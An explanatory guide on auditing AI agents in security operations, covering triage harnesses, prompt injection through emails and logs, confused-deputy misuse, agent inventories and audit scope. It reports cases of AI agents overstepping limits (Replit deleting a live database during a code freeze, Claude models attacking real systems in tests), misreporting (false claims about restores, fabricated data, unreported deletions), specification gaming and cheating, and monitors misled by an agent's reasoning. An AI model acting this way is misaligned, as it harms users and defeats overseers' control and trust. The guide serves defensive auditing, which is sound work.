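# Auditing AI agents in security operations: memory, tool permissions and records of autonomous actions

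## What an AI agent in a security team consists of

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to reach a goal. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as a log search or a command that disconnects a machine from the network. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after producing an answer, an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next until it reaches a conclusion or its step limit.

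Security teams want agents mainly because of the volume of alerts. A security operations centre (SOC) consists of the people and systems that monitor an organisation's networks and respond to alerts. Its analysts may face tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are real compromises, according to Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. In a first pass called triage, analysts close each alert or escalate it for deeper investigation. A closed alert may not be reviewed again, so closing one wrongly can let an attack continue undetected.

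Security teams can use AI for much more than triage. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a 2026 guidance paper from Australia's cyber security agency, lists what AI could do under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover). Before any incident, AI can search software inventories for outdated components, link several minor weaknesses into one workable attack path, or review source code whenever a developer submits a change. During an incident, it can combine alerts and logs into a single account, run several response playbooks in parallel and start recovery steps, with a person approving anything destructive or irreversible. Not all of these tasks require an agent, though running playbooks at machine speed more or less does.

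*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes similar uses. It lists security agents as one of three possible enterprise uses to study. These agents would analyse security information and then take or recommend action, and the paper describes their risk as elevated because security data is so sensitive. Both documents describe what agencies propose or expect, and neither reports how many teams run agents today.

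### One alert, from arrival to action

In this invented example, a company's SOC runs a triage agent that handles 2,000 alerts a day and makes about 12 tool calls for each, or about 24,000 calls a day. Its seven tools let it read alerts, read the mailbox where staff report suspected phishing, search logs, look things up on the web, update tickets, isolate a machine and edit firewall rules. It also keeps notes that all its sessions share. Twelve calls per alert is towards the high end of the caps in Tsegai and colleagues' experiments, which ranged from 3 to 15 depending on the agent's design.

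One morning, an alert arrives about a laptop in the accounts department that has connected to a web address no one at the company has visited before. The alert goes to the harness, the program around the model that supplies its prompts, runs its tool calls and manages its memory. The harness opens a session and fills the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at one time. This text includes the SOC's standing instructions, descriptions of the seven tools, the alert, and any notes from earlier sessions that seem relevant.

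The model can only produce text, so it writes a request to search the logs for this laptop over the past hour. The harness runs the search with the agent's credentials and adds the results to the end of the context window. Then the model runs again on the longer text. It requests a web lookup of the address, and after that a check of the phishing mailbox, where a colleague has reported an email containing the same link. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes this cycle of reasoning, acting and observing as the typical design of an agent, and Booth and colleagues' diagram of an agentic architecture shows much the same loop.

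After ten calls, the evidence points to a successful phishing email. The model outputs a command to isolate the laptop, and the harness runs it, disconnecting the laptop from the network. A final call updates the ticket. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval for actions that change the state of a live system, as isolating a machine does. It would let agents act alone only when the action is narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible.

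Before the session closes, the agent writes a note to persistent memory that the address belongs to a phishing campaign. Persistent memory is the information an agent stores in one session and reads in later ones. A session that afternoon, on a different alert, may start with the note in its context and rely on the conclusion without seeing the evidence, because the first session's context window is gone. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, warns that an agent can carry a flawed premise forward long after the original source has gone. The flaw may be a mistake, or an attacker may have planted it, which is called memory poisoning.

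Some harnesses split the work among sub-agents, each with its own instructions and context window. Tsegai and colleagues built AIDA, a triage system of this kind. A Strategist plans the investigation and commits to a proposed verdict, and an Executor runs the searches. An Adversary then challenges the verdict without access to the Strategist's private reasoning, and a Judge either decides or sends the case back for more evidence.

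Their experiment illustrates how much the harness matters. They gave five common agent designs the same 1,247 alerts, the same search tools and the same model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Each of the five wrongly closed at least 40.4% of the 225 alerts that belonged to an attack. AIDA, using the same model, wrongly closed 3.1%, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, against 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. Empty searches explain part of the failure. One design, which alternated reasoning with searching, closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as grounds for closing the case, although it shows only that one particular search found nothing.

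The alerts came from a single recorded four-day scenario, and nearly all the attack alerts were about web server scanning. Newer models would probably miss fewer of them. But changing only the harness cut the miss rate by a factor of about thirteen, and an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters did nearly as well inside AIDA as GPT-4.1. An auditor who records only the model's name and version has therefore described only part of the agent.

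### Why a model can take data for an instruction

In the laptop case, the SOC's instructions, the log lines and a stranger's email all reached the model as text in one context window. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model wrongly follows a piece of text as an instruction. In a direct injection, someone with access to the agent types the text. In an indirect injection, the text is hidden in a web page, document or tool output that the agent reads, and its writer may have no access to the agent. For example, a job applicant could hide an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's screening system to approve it. The obvious route to the triage agent is the phishing mailbox, which collects emails from hostile strangers.

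A model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts each one from those before it. The harness adds markers to the sequence to show where the SOC's instructions end and a tool's output begins. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* points out that only these markers distinguish the parts. The model processes a malicious line in an email with the same computation it uses for a legitimate instruction.

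In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison security professionals often make between the two attacks is misleading. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands into something like a web form. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the data, so the database engine never runs the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent point at which to enforce that separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". David C prefers to see the model as a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges gets to act for them, and says no patch will fix this weakness.

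Current models convert every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and place instructions and data in the same vector space. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible in such a model as long as nothing in the architecture enforces a separation between the two. The proof would not apply to a future architecture that did.

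A filter that screens text before the model reads it can miss a prompt injection, because filters look for telltale signs that an injection need not contain. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested detectors on 8,400 ordinary-looking business emails. The hostile and benign versions shared the same professional body and differed in one clause, which claimed some authority in the hostile version. Prompt Guard 2, a detector from Meta, scored 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It may well do better against cruder attacks, but attackers can choose subtle ones.

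Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% on OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection in October 2026, according to 鲍's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. These figures are compatible with the impossibility proof, which rules out a guarantee but not a low failure rate. It is unclear how far they apply to a particular SOC, because the vendors did not test that SOC's harness or its seven tools, and an agent that reads a phishing mailbox all day gives attackers many attempts.

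An auditor should therefore assume that some injection will eventually succeed and ask what the agent could then do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organizations, takes this position. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and places the security rules outside the model, at the points where the agent reads files, runs commands, uses the network or writes to its memory.

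### Attack surface and audit

Taken together, the points at which someone could influence a system, enter it or take data from it are its attack surface. NIST's *attack surface* entry, in the institute's glossary of security terms, uses nearly the same words. For the invented triage agent the surface looks like this:

| Part of the agent | Where an outsider's text can come in | What the agent can change or send out |
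|---|---|---|
| Read alerts | File names, web addresses and other details copied into the alert | Nothing |
| Read phishing mailbox | The whole email | Nothing |
| Search logs | Requests that outsiders sent to the company's systems | Nothing |
| Look up on the web | Any page that the lookup returns | The query itself, which leaves the company |
| Update tickets | Ticket text, if the agent reads it back | The account that analysts work from |
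| Isolate a machine | None directly | A machine's connection to the network |
| Edit firewall rules | None directly | Which traffic the company lets in and out |
| Notes store | Anything an earlier session copied into a note | What every later session reads |

The Frontier Model Forum identifies three capabilities that are especially dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The triage agent has all three, through the logs, the mailbox and the web lookup. A company that buys such an agent therefore also has to protect the agent itself, and the Australian Signals Directorate tells buyers to secure defensive AI "as part of the attack surface".

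NIST's *audit* entry defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for gathering evidence and judging objectively how far set criteria are met. The organisation can do this itself or bring in an outside party. One criterion for the triage agent might be a company rule that a named person must approve every firewall change. NIST's *security audit* entry also includes detecting breaches and recommending changes. The audit scope is the written list of systems, identities, data stores and periods that the audit covers. An auditor may never open the notes store if the list leaves it out.

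Much of the evidence comes from the audit trail, the ordered set of records from which a reader can reconstruct what happened. NIST's *audit trail* entry requires the record to run from the start of a security-relevant event to its result. At 24,000 tool calls a day, the triage agent's trail for 90 days would cover 2.16 million calls. Keeping those records is separate from auditing them, so a company can have a complete trail that no one has examined. An older NIST handbook, *An Introduction to Computer Security*, describes the trail as a series of records and auditing as the review and analysis of controls.

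An audit covers questions that live monitoring does not, although people sometimes offer monitoring as a substitute. NIST defines *continuous monitoring* as maintaining constant awareness of threats and weaknesses to support an organisation's decisions about risk. If the triage agent isolated thirty machines in ten minutes, monitoring should raise the alarm while it was happening. An auditor would ask weeks later why the agent had the power to do this without a person's approval, and whether anyone had decided that it should.

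NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes a test in which assessors try to get around or defeat a system's security features. A tester might send a harmless prompt injection to the phishing mailbox and watch whether the triage agent obeys it. If the agent obeys, the tester has found a vulnerability, but if it doesn't, other attempts might still work. The test doesn't show whether the agent's permissions match the company's policy, though an auditor can use the tester's report as additional evidence.

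## How agents in operational systems are misused or go wrong

Suppose an auditor finds that the triage agent changed a firewall rule to let traffic through to an unfamiliar address. An outsider may have caused this by hiding instructions in an email. An employee may have asked for the change in a ticket after the network team refused it. Or the agent may have changed the rule on its own initiative because the old one blocked a web lookup it needed for its task. The firewall's log shows the same change by the same account in all three cases. To tell them apart, the auditor needs to know what the agent read, who asked it for what, and what goal it was working towards.

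### The Five Eyes guidance

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, sorts the risks of AI agents into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario. The guidance covers agents in any kind of organisation. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

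| Risk group | Where the weakness lies | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals or imitates its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Poor choices at set-up, such as checking permissions only at start-up | An attacker takes over a support agent's scheduling component, benefits from old permission decisions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
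| Behaviour | The agent acts in a way that its developers or owners did not intend | A patching agent deletes firewall logs at an insider's request |
| Structural | Agents and tools depend on one another, so a fault in one spreads | Agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth until resources run short, accept each other's false outputs, and bring in a malicious tool |
| Accountability | No one can trace an action to its cause | Several agents handle a payment, something goes wrong, and their scattered logs do not show where |

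The groups overlap. The patching agent is listed under behaviour, but it could do no harm without its excessive permissions, which belong under privilege. The overlap matters little to a designer, who has to fix both problems. An auditor usually starts from an event and works backwards, so it helps an auditor more to sort the risks by who or what started the incident.

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the possible adversaries: an outsider who uses the agent directly, someone who controls content the agent reads, a supplier of a compromised component, an insider or developer, and someone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. The list does not cover agents that cause harm without any adversary, although such harm has occurred.

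The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Read literally, this advice rules out the triage agent, which searches the whole company's logs and can cut machines off from the network. But the Australian agency's separate paper on cyber defence describes AI that runs response playbooks. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended starting with lower-risk uses and widening them as confidence grows. A company that gives an agent powers over live systems therefore goes beyond the most cautious official advice. It may have good reasons, and an auditor should ask to see them in writing, with the name of the person who accepted the risk.

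### How an agent becomes a confused deputy

In the procurement scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to make the agent alter contracts and approve payments, without triggering an alert.

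The procurement agent has become the attacker's confused deputy. When the agent sends a payment approval, the payment system checks whether the agent is allowed to approve payments. Because it is, the approval goes through. The system doesn't check which person or tool prompted the request, and may have no way to identify them. Its log then accurately records a permitted action by a valid account. The agencies point out that such logs look legitimate and delay detection.

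An employee can use the same weakness without compromising anything. The patching agent in the guidance has write access across the file systems of company devices so that it can install updates. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a security patch and clear the firewall logs in the same request, and the agent does both. A better model might flag the request to clear the logs, but nothing outside the model would stop the agent, because its permissions cover both jobs.

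The agencies recommend controls that would have stopped the deletion whatever the model did. They advise running agents in an environment with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it. They also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An auditor can check the first two controls by reading the agent's permissions and then attempting a deletion on a test machine.

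To look for past misuse, the auditor can take each consequential action, find the person whose request led to it, and compare the action with what that person could have done under their own account. In the patching case, the auditor would find that the agent deleted firewall logs on behalf of an employee who had no right to touch them. A mismatch doesn't prove wrongdoing, because companies often give an agent extra permissions so that staff can get routine tasks done, such as resetting a password, without holding those permissions themselves. But the auditor can ask whether anyone decided that staff should be able to get this particular task done. If the records name only the agent, the auditor can't make the comparison, which is itself a finding.

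### Outsiders and the text that a SOC has to read

A SOC can't lower the risk of prompt injection by keeping strangers' text away from its agents, as many businesses can, because reading that text is much of the job. Its processes also increase the proportion of hostile text that the triage agent reads, because staff forward suspicious emails to the phishing mailbox and detection rules pick out log events that look like attacks.

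The agent that reads this text also has powers that an attacker could use. An attacker might want it to do too little, such as closing an alert about a real break-in, or too much, such as isolating the payroll server on payday. Requiring a person's approval before the agent isolates a machine guards against the second but not the first, because closing an alert changes nothing on the network and may need no approval. An auditor should therefore check the controls on both actions.

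Attackers can place text in logs as well as in emails, though logs are a less obvious route because the company's own systems write them. A web server logs details of each request, and the visitor's software supplies some of those details, so anyone who can send the server a request can put text in its log. An attacker can also put text in a file's name, which then appears in any alert that a security product raises about the file.

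Researchers at the security firm Tenable showed in 2024 that this could work against Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI assistant for its cloud customers, which can explain log entries. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the researchers sent a web request that left hostile text in a customer's log. When a user later asked the assistant about the logs, the model followed the text, and its answer could include a convincing link to a phishing site. Any question that made the assistant search the logs could be enough, even if it wasn't about that entry, such as which cloud function had run most recently. The hostile text was hard to notice because it appeared only if the user opened an extra panel of details.

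Tenable warned that an attacker might also have taken unauthorised actions through other services connected to the assistant. It rated the flaw as medium. Google received the report on 19 December 2024 and told Tenable 76 days later, on 5 March 2025, that it had fixed the problem. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) covered the flaw and two others in Gemini that September, after Google had fixed all three.

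Google responded by making links in the assistant's log summaries unclickable. This prevents the harmful result, but text from a stranger's request can still reach the model through the log. The fix may be enough for an assistant that only answers questions, since a person has to act on the answer before anything happens. It would do little for the triage agent, which can isolate a machine without anyone clicking on anything.

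A SOC also cannot count on finding a model that resists every indirect prompt injection. In a contest that Gray Swan reported in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 such attempts against 13 leading models, and at least some succeeded against every model.

To establish that an injection occurred, an auditor needs the original text that entered the agent's context window, its source, and the actions that followed. A summary of the log is not enough, because an attacker can corrupt the summary, as happened in the Cloud Assist case. The auditor looks for an action that the alert doesn't explain, such as a firewall change during a routine phishing case, and then reads what the agent took in just before it. If nothing in that session explains the action, an attacker may have put false content into the agent's notes during an earlier session.

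An outsider may also bypass the model by stealing the agent's credentials. The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations protect badly, share among several agents or never change. An attacker with the triage agent's key could edit the firewall directly. The firewall would log the change under the agent's name, but the harness would have no record of the call. If the harness logs every call, a change that appears in the firewall's log but not in the harness's is strong evidence that someone used the credentials outside the harness.

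### Insiders who change the agent

Some insiders can alter an agent as well as make requests of it. Dehghantanha points out that developers and other insiders have direct access to an agent's configuration, instructions and secrets. They could deliberately weaken its safeguards, for example by switching off its logging. They can also do this by mistake, and auditors will probably see mistakes more often than deliberate changes.

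Suppose an engineer writes in the triage agent's standing instructions that alerts from a certain server come from a test and need no investigation. If that is wrong, or if the instruction stays in place after the test ends, the agent will keep closing real alerts from that server. Each session will look correct because the agent followed its instructions, so an auditor who samples only the agent's actions could pass all of them.

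The evidence here is the change history of the instructions, tool list, approval rules and logging settings. It should show who made each change, when, and who else reviewed it. The auditor can then compare the agent's behaviour before and after each change. If the agent closed 60% of the server's alerts in March and 100% in April, the auditor should ask what changed at the end of March. The auditor should also check what changed just before any gap in the records, since a gap that begins minutes after someone edits the logging settings is unlikely to be a coincidence.

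### Damage with no attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which no one may change the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, wiping out data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported.

Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. But this freeze existed only as text in the agent's context, and the agent still had the access it needed to make changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to live data during development sessions because development and production used the same database, which Lemkin's team had not realised. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development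 and production databases, improved its system for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

After the deletion, the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. When he tried, the restore worked. The agent had already been covering up bugs with made-up data and reports, according to his posts in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). When asked for an explanation, it said it had "panicked" at empty query results. A model's explanation of its actions is also generated text, and can be as wrong as the agent's claim about the restore. Press reports nevertheless repeated the explanation, and it resembles the behavior of the triage agents in Tsegai and colleagues' experiment, which often closed real cases after empty searches. An auditor should take the sequence of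 events from the database's own log and test the backup independently.

The Replit agent broke an explicit instruction, but an agent can also do harm while pursuing the goal its user gave it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not explicitly approved and the assistant could not undo. The directorate described this as specification gaming, in which an agent meets its stated goal in a way that conflicts with the goal's purpose. The Five Eyes guidance gives an example closer to security work, in which an agent with the goal of keeping a system running might disable security updates because they require restarts.

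A triage agent whose goal is to shorten the alert queue could close alerts without investigating them. To check for this, auditors could review the agent's goal and any measure of success the company set, and have people reinvestigate a sample of closed alerts. The number of searches per alert may also help. If it fell from twelve to two when the company introduced a target for closing times, the agent may have started skipping investigative steps, though it may also have become more efficient.

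Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of such incidents, of which 622 involve destructive actions. An AI classifier rated nearly four fifths of the reports as negligible or minor and 121 as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. No one has verified the reports or knows how many tasks went well over the same period, so they show what kinds of things go wrong but not how often.

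### When an agent's stated reasons mislead

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model was told to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. It was also told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped once it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked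 outside systems after failing to abort its task. OpenAI's models had also left a test environment that summer and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this as their belief. By September, Anthropic had revised its view and found biased reasoning, in which the models dismissed good evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task although it could do harm. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

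Anthropic reached this view partly by rerunning the models from points in the original records and changing what they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed Mythos 5's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was allowed. The model went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that no one had authorised the attack. None of the original instructions had named the systems that were in or out of bounds. An auditor can check that a security agent's instructions name these systems, and that network rules enforce the limits if the model ignores them.

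Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring programs would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught this behaviour reliably. But a set of monitors that use the model's written reasoning to look for sabotage and recklessness after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. A human auditor could make the same mistake, so it is safer to establish from the tool records what the agent did, and to whom, before reading its stated reasons.

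The tests differed from ordinary use because Anthropic had switched off safeguards that ship with its products, as is standard for such tests, and had told the models to attack a target. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence. The research organisation METR agreed to investigate independently. An agent that a company uses for its own penetration testing works in conditions much closer to these tests than a triage agent that only investigates alerts.

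### What published cheating rates leave open

Anthropic's cases are only a handful of events, but one test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%. At the high end, Faisal (2026) reported scores of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

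Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A security agent that runs short of space for logs could make a similar choice.

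Gray Swan's cheating rates do not predict how often the SOC's triage agent would cheat. Applied to the agent's 2,000 alerts a day, a rate of 0.8% would give 16 and a rate of 62.8% would give 1,256, but Gray Swan did not test this company's alerts, tools, instructions or harness. Tsegai and colleagues' experiment showed how much the harness alone can matter. An average rate also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating occurred in. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, and the SOC's work might resemble that one scenario. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

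The cheating rates also leave out much of what can go wrong, such as an agent that misreads a log and dismisses a real attack. Nor does a low rate mean that a model resists attackers. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, yet they were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection. The ranking is still useful to a buyer, since a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise, but it can't replace a test of the SOC's own agent.

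How often models cheat on security tasks depends heavily on the set-up. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 offensive security exercises, and people or programs audited each of the 1,518 records. When models had no instructions about cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more when instructed not to. Earlier audits of similar exercises found cheating in 0.3% of logs or 3.4% of successful runs. The difference comes partly from what each audit counted, and may also come from how thoroughly the records were checked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

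Rates measured on single agents may also underestimate how often agents misbehave in a group. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when a label marked it as rejected. Vaid did not test security triage, but the triage agent's sessions share a notes store, and a note that records a shortcut might spread it in the same way. An auditor who finds one session taking a shortcut should look for the earliest session that took it, and then for every later session that read that earliest session's notes.

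A SOC can get a more relevant rate by running old alerts with known outcomes through its own harness, with the tools disconnected from live systems. Someone then has to check both whether each verdict was right and how the agent reached it. In Kouremetis's unprompted runs, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

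## How to set the audit scope and find every agent

Replaying old alerts through the triage agent tests only that agent, and the SOC may be running others that the auditor doesn't know about. In a release from OWASP (2025), an open community that publishes security guidance, Keren Katz said that companies often don't realise agents are running in their environments. Ariel Fogel, who co-led a later OWASP report, said most organisations deploy agents faster than they can govern them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026). Both work for security companies, which benefit from such warnings, but the problem is plausible. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for government agencies in the Australian state of New South Wales, points out that a team can deploy an agent in minutes.

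The auditor starts by finding the agents and making sure that each has an owner. The auditor then lists each agent's parts and writes the scope statement and the pass criteria before testing begins.

### Finding the agents

Software that meets the definition of an agent belongs on the list even if the vendor calls it an assistant or a copilot. An assistant that only answers questions should also go on the list, with a note, because an update could give it tools.

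The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and periodically comparing it with the agents that are actually running. Any agent or key missing from the registry should get no access. The agencies don't explain how to establish which agents are running, but a company's ordinary records can help. Each has a different blind spot:

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
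|---|---|---|
| Agent registry | Agents that someone declared | Agents that no one declared, and changes since the entry |
| Issued credentials | Accounts and keys that software uses, including keys for model services | An agent that borrows an employee's login or another agent's account |
| Outbound network traffic | Connections to model developers' services | Agents on a vendor's servers, and models that run inside the company |
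| Installed connectors | Links through which an assistant reaches mail, files or tickets | Tools that a harness calls directly |
| Vendor feature settings | Assistants that a supplier switched on by default | Software the company built itself, and features with no visible setting |

The auditor should take each of the five lists from the system that produces it. If the team that runs the agents prepares them all from its registry, the lists will agree but share the registry's omissions. Names often differ between systems, so it is safer to match entries by account, machine or network address. Any unmatched entry needs an explanation, including a registry entry with no running agent.

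In the invented company, the triage agent is the SOC's only entry in the registry. But the list of credentials contains a working key for a pilot agent that the SOC thought it had retired in May. Network traffic also shows the triage agent's server connecting to two model developers, although the registry names only one. The second connection comes from the web lookup. The registry describes it as a simple tool, but the harness hands each lookup to a second model, which decides which links to follow and returns a summary. This web reader is a sub-agent, and its key came with the harness, so the company's list of credentials does not include it.

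The connectors add nothing new, but the ticketing system's settings show an assistant that the vendor switched on in a routine update. It reads tickets and closes those it classifies as duplicates. It runs on the vendor's servers under a built-in account, so it appears in none of the other four records. eCommerceNews Australia recommends that inventories include agents like this one, which are embedded in platforms such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, Salesforce and ServiceNow.

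The ticket assistant could do real damage. Suppose the triage agent correctly escalates an attack, and the assistant then closes the ticket as a duplicate. An audit based on the registry would pass the triage agent because it did its job.

The inventory may be incomplete even if all five records agree. If an analyst pastes logs into an agent on a personal laptop, using a personal account, none of the records will show it. Interviews with analysts may reveal such use, especially if they don't expect punishment for admitting it. The auditor can also ask a colleague to start a harmless unregistered agent and check which records show it.

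### Naming owners and listing the parts

Digital NSW recommends one accountable owner for each agent, from the business side if the agent automates a business process and from IT if it automates infrastructure. An agent that spans both gets a primary and a secondary owner, and someone also oversees any workflow that involves several agents. By default, no owner should have more than three to five agents. The guidance gives no evidence for that limit, but someone who owns forty agents is unlikely to know what each of them can do. An auditor can check whether an agent's owner is accountable in practice by asking them what the agent can change and how to stop it.

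In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agents to its technical standard for government AI. The addendum requires agencies to make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, even those it reached autonomously over several steps. In the invented company, the web reader and the ticket assistant have no owner when the audit begins, so the company has to appoint one for each.

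The owner and the auditor then list the agent's parts: its model, harness, tools, identities, memory stores, data sources and sub-agents. The list should also include version numbers and the agent's standing instructions. For each tool, it should show whether the agent can read, write or delete. For each data source, it should show who can add text to it, because that determines where a prompt injection could enter.

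Sub-agents are easy to miss because some harnesses create them during a task and remove them afterwards. The list should therefore include the sub-agents running on the day of the audit, the kinds the harness may create, and the access they receive. The auditor can check the list by following a few sessions from alert to closure and confirming that it includes everything involved.

### The scope statement and the pass criteria

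For the invented company, the scope statement fits on one page:

| | Triage agent | Web reader | Ticket assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the auditor found it | Registry | Network traffic | Vendor feature settings |
| Owner | Head of the SOC | Head of the SOC, newly appointed | IT service manager, newly appointed |
| Model | Named model and version | Smaller model from a second developer | Unknown, ask the vendor |
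| Harness | Bought from a security vendor | Same harness | Ticketing vendor's own |
| Tools | All seven | Opening web pages and following links | Reading and closing tickets |
| Identities | One service account | Key supplied with the harness | Vendor's built-in account |
| Memory | Shared notes store | None, but its summaries can end up in notes | Unknown, ask the vendor |
| Data sources | Alerts, mailbox, logs, tickets, the web reader's summaries | Any public web page | All tickets, including text copied from emails |
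| Sub-agents | Web reader | None | Unknown, ask the vendor |
| Period | 1 September to 29 November 2026 | Same | From the date the vendor switched it on |
| Left out | How the developer trained the model | Same | Vendor's internal systems |

The retired pilot needs its own entry. The company should revoke the key at once, and the auditor should check whether anyone has used it since May.

Writing "unknown" in the table is better than leaving a row out, because readers can't tell an omitted part from one that doesn't exist. The statement should also give the reason for each exclusion. Leaving out the model's training is reasonable, since the company can't examine it and can test the finished agent instead. The fact that another team runs the database would not be a good reason to leave out the notes store.

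The auditor should write the pass criteria before seeing any results. If a test shows that the agent wrongly closes 2% of attack alerts, people will be tempted to decide that 2% is acceptable. The Digital Transformation Agency likewise requires agencies to define success criteria at the design stage. Criteria for the SOC might include these:

- Every running agent has a registry entry and a named owner, with no exceptions.
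- A named person approved each firewall change before the agent made it, with no exceptions.
- Every note in the notes store identifies the session that wrote it and the source of its content.
- The triage agent wrongly closes fewer than 1% of alerts that belong to real attacks.

The search found two agents missing from the registry, so the SOC has already failed the requirement for registry entries and owners. The SOC can add the agents before testing begins, but the finding should stay in the audit report.

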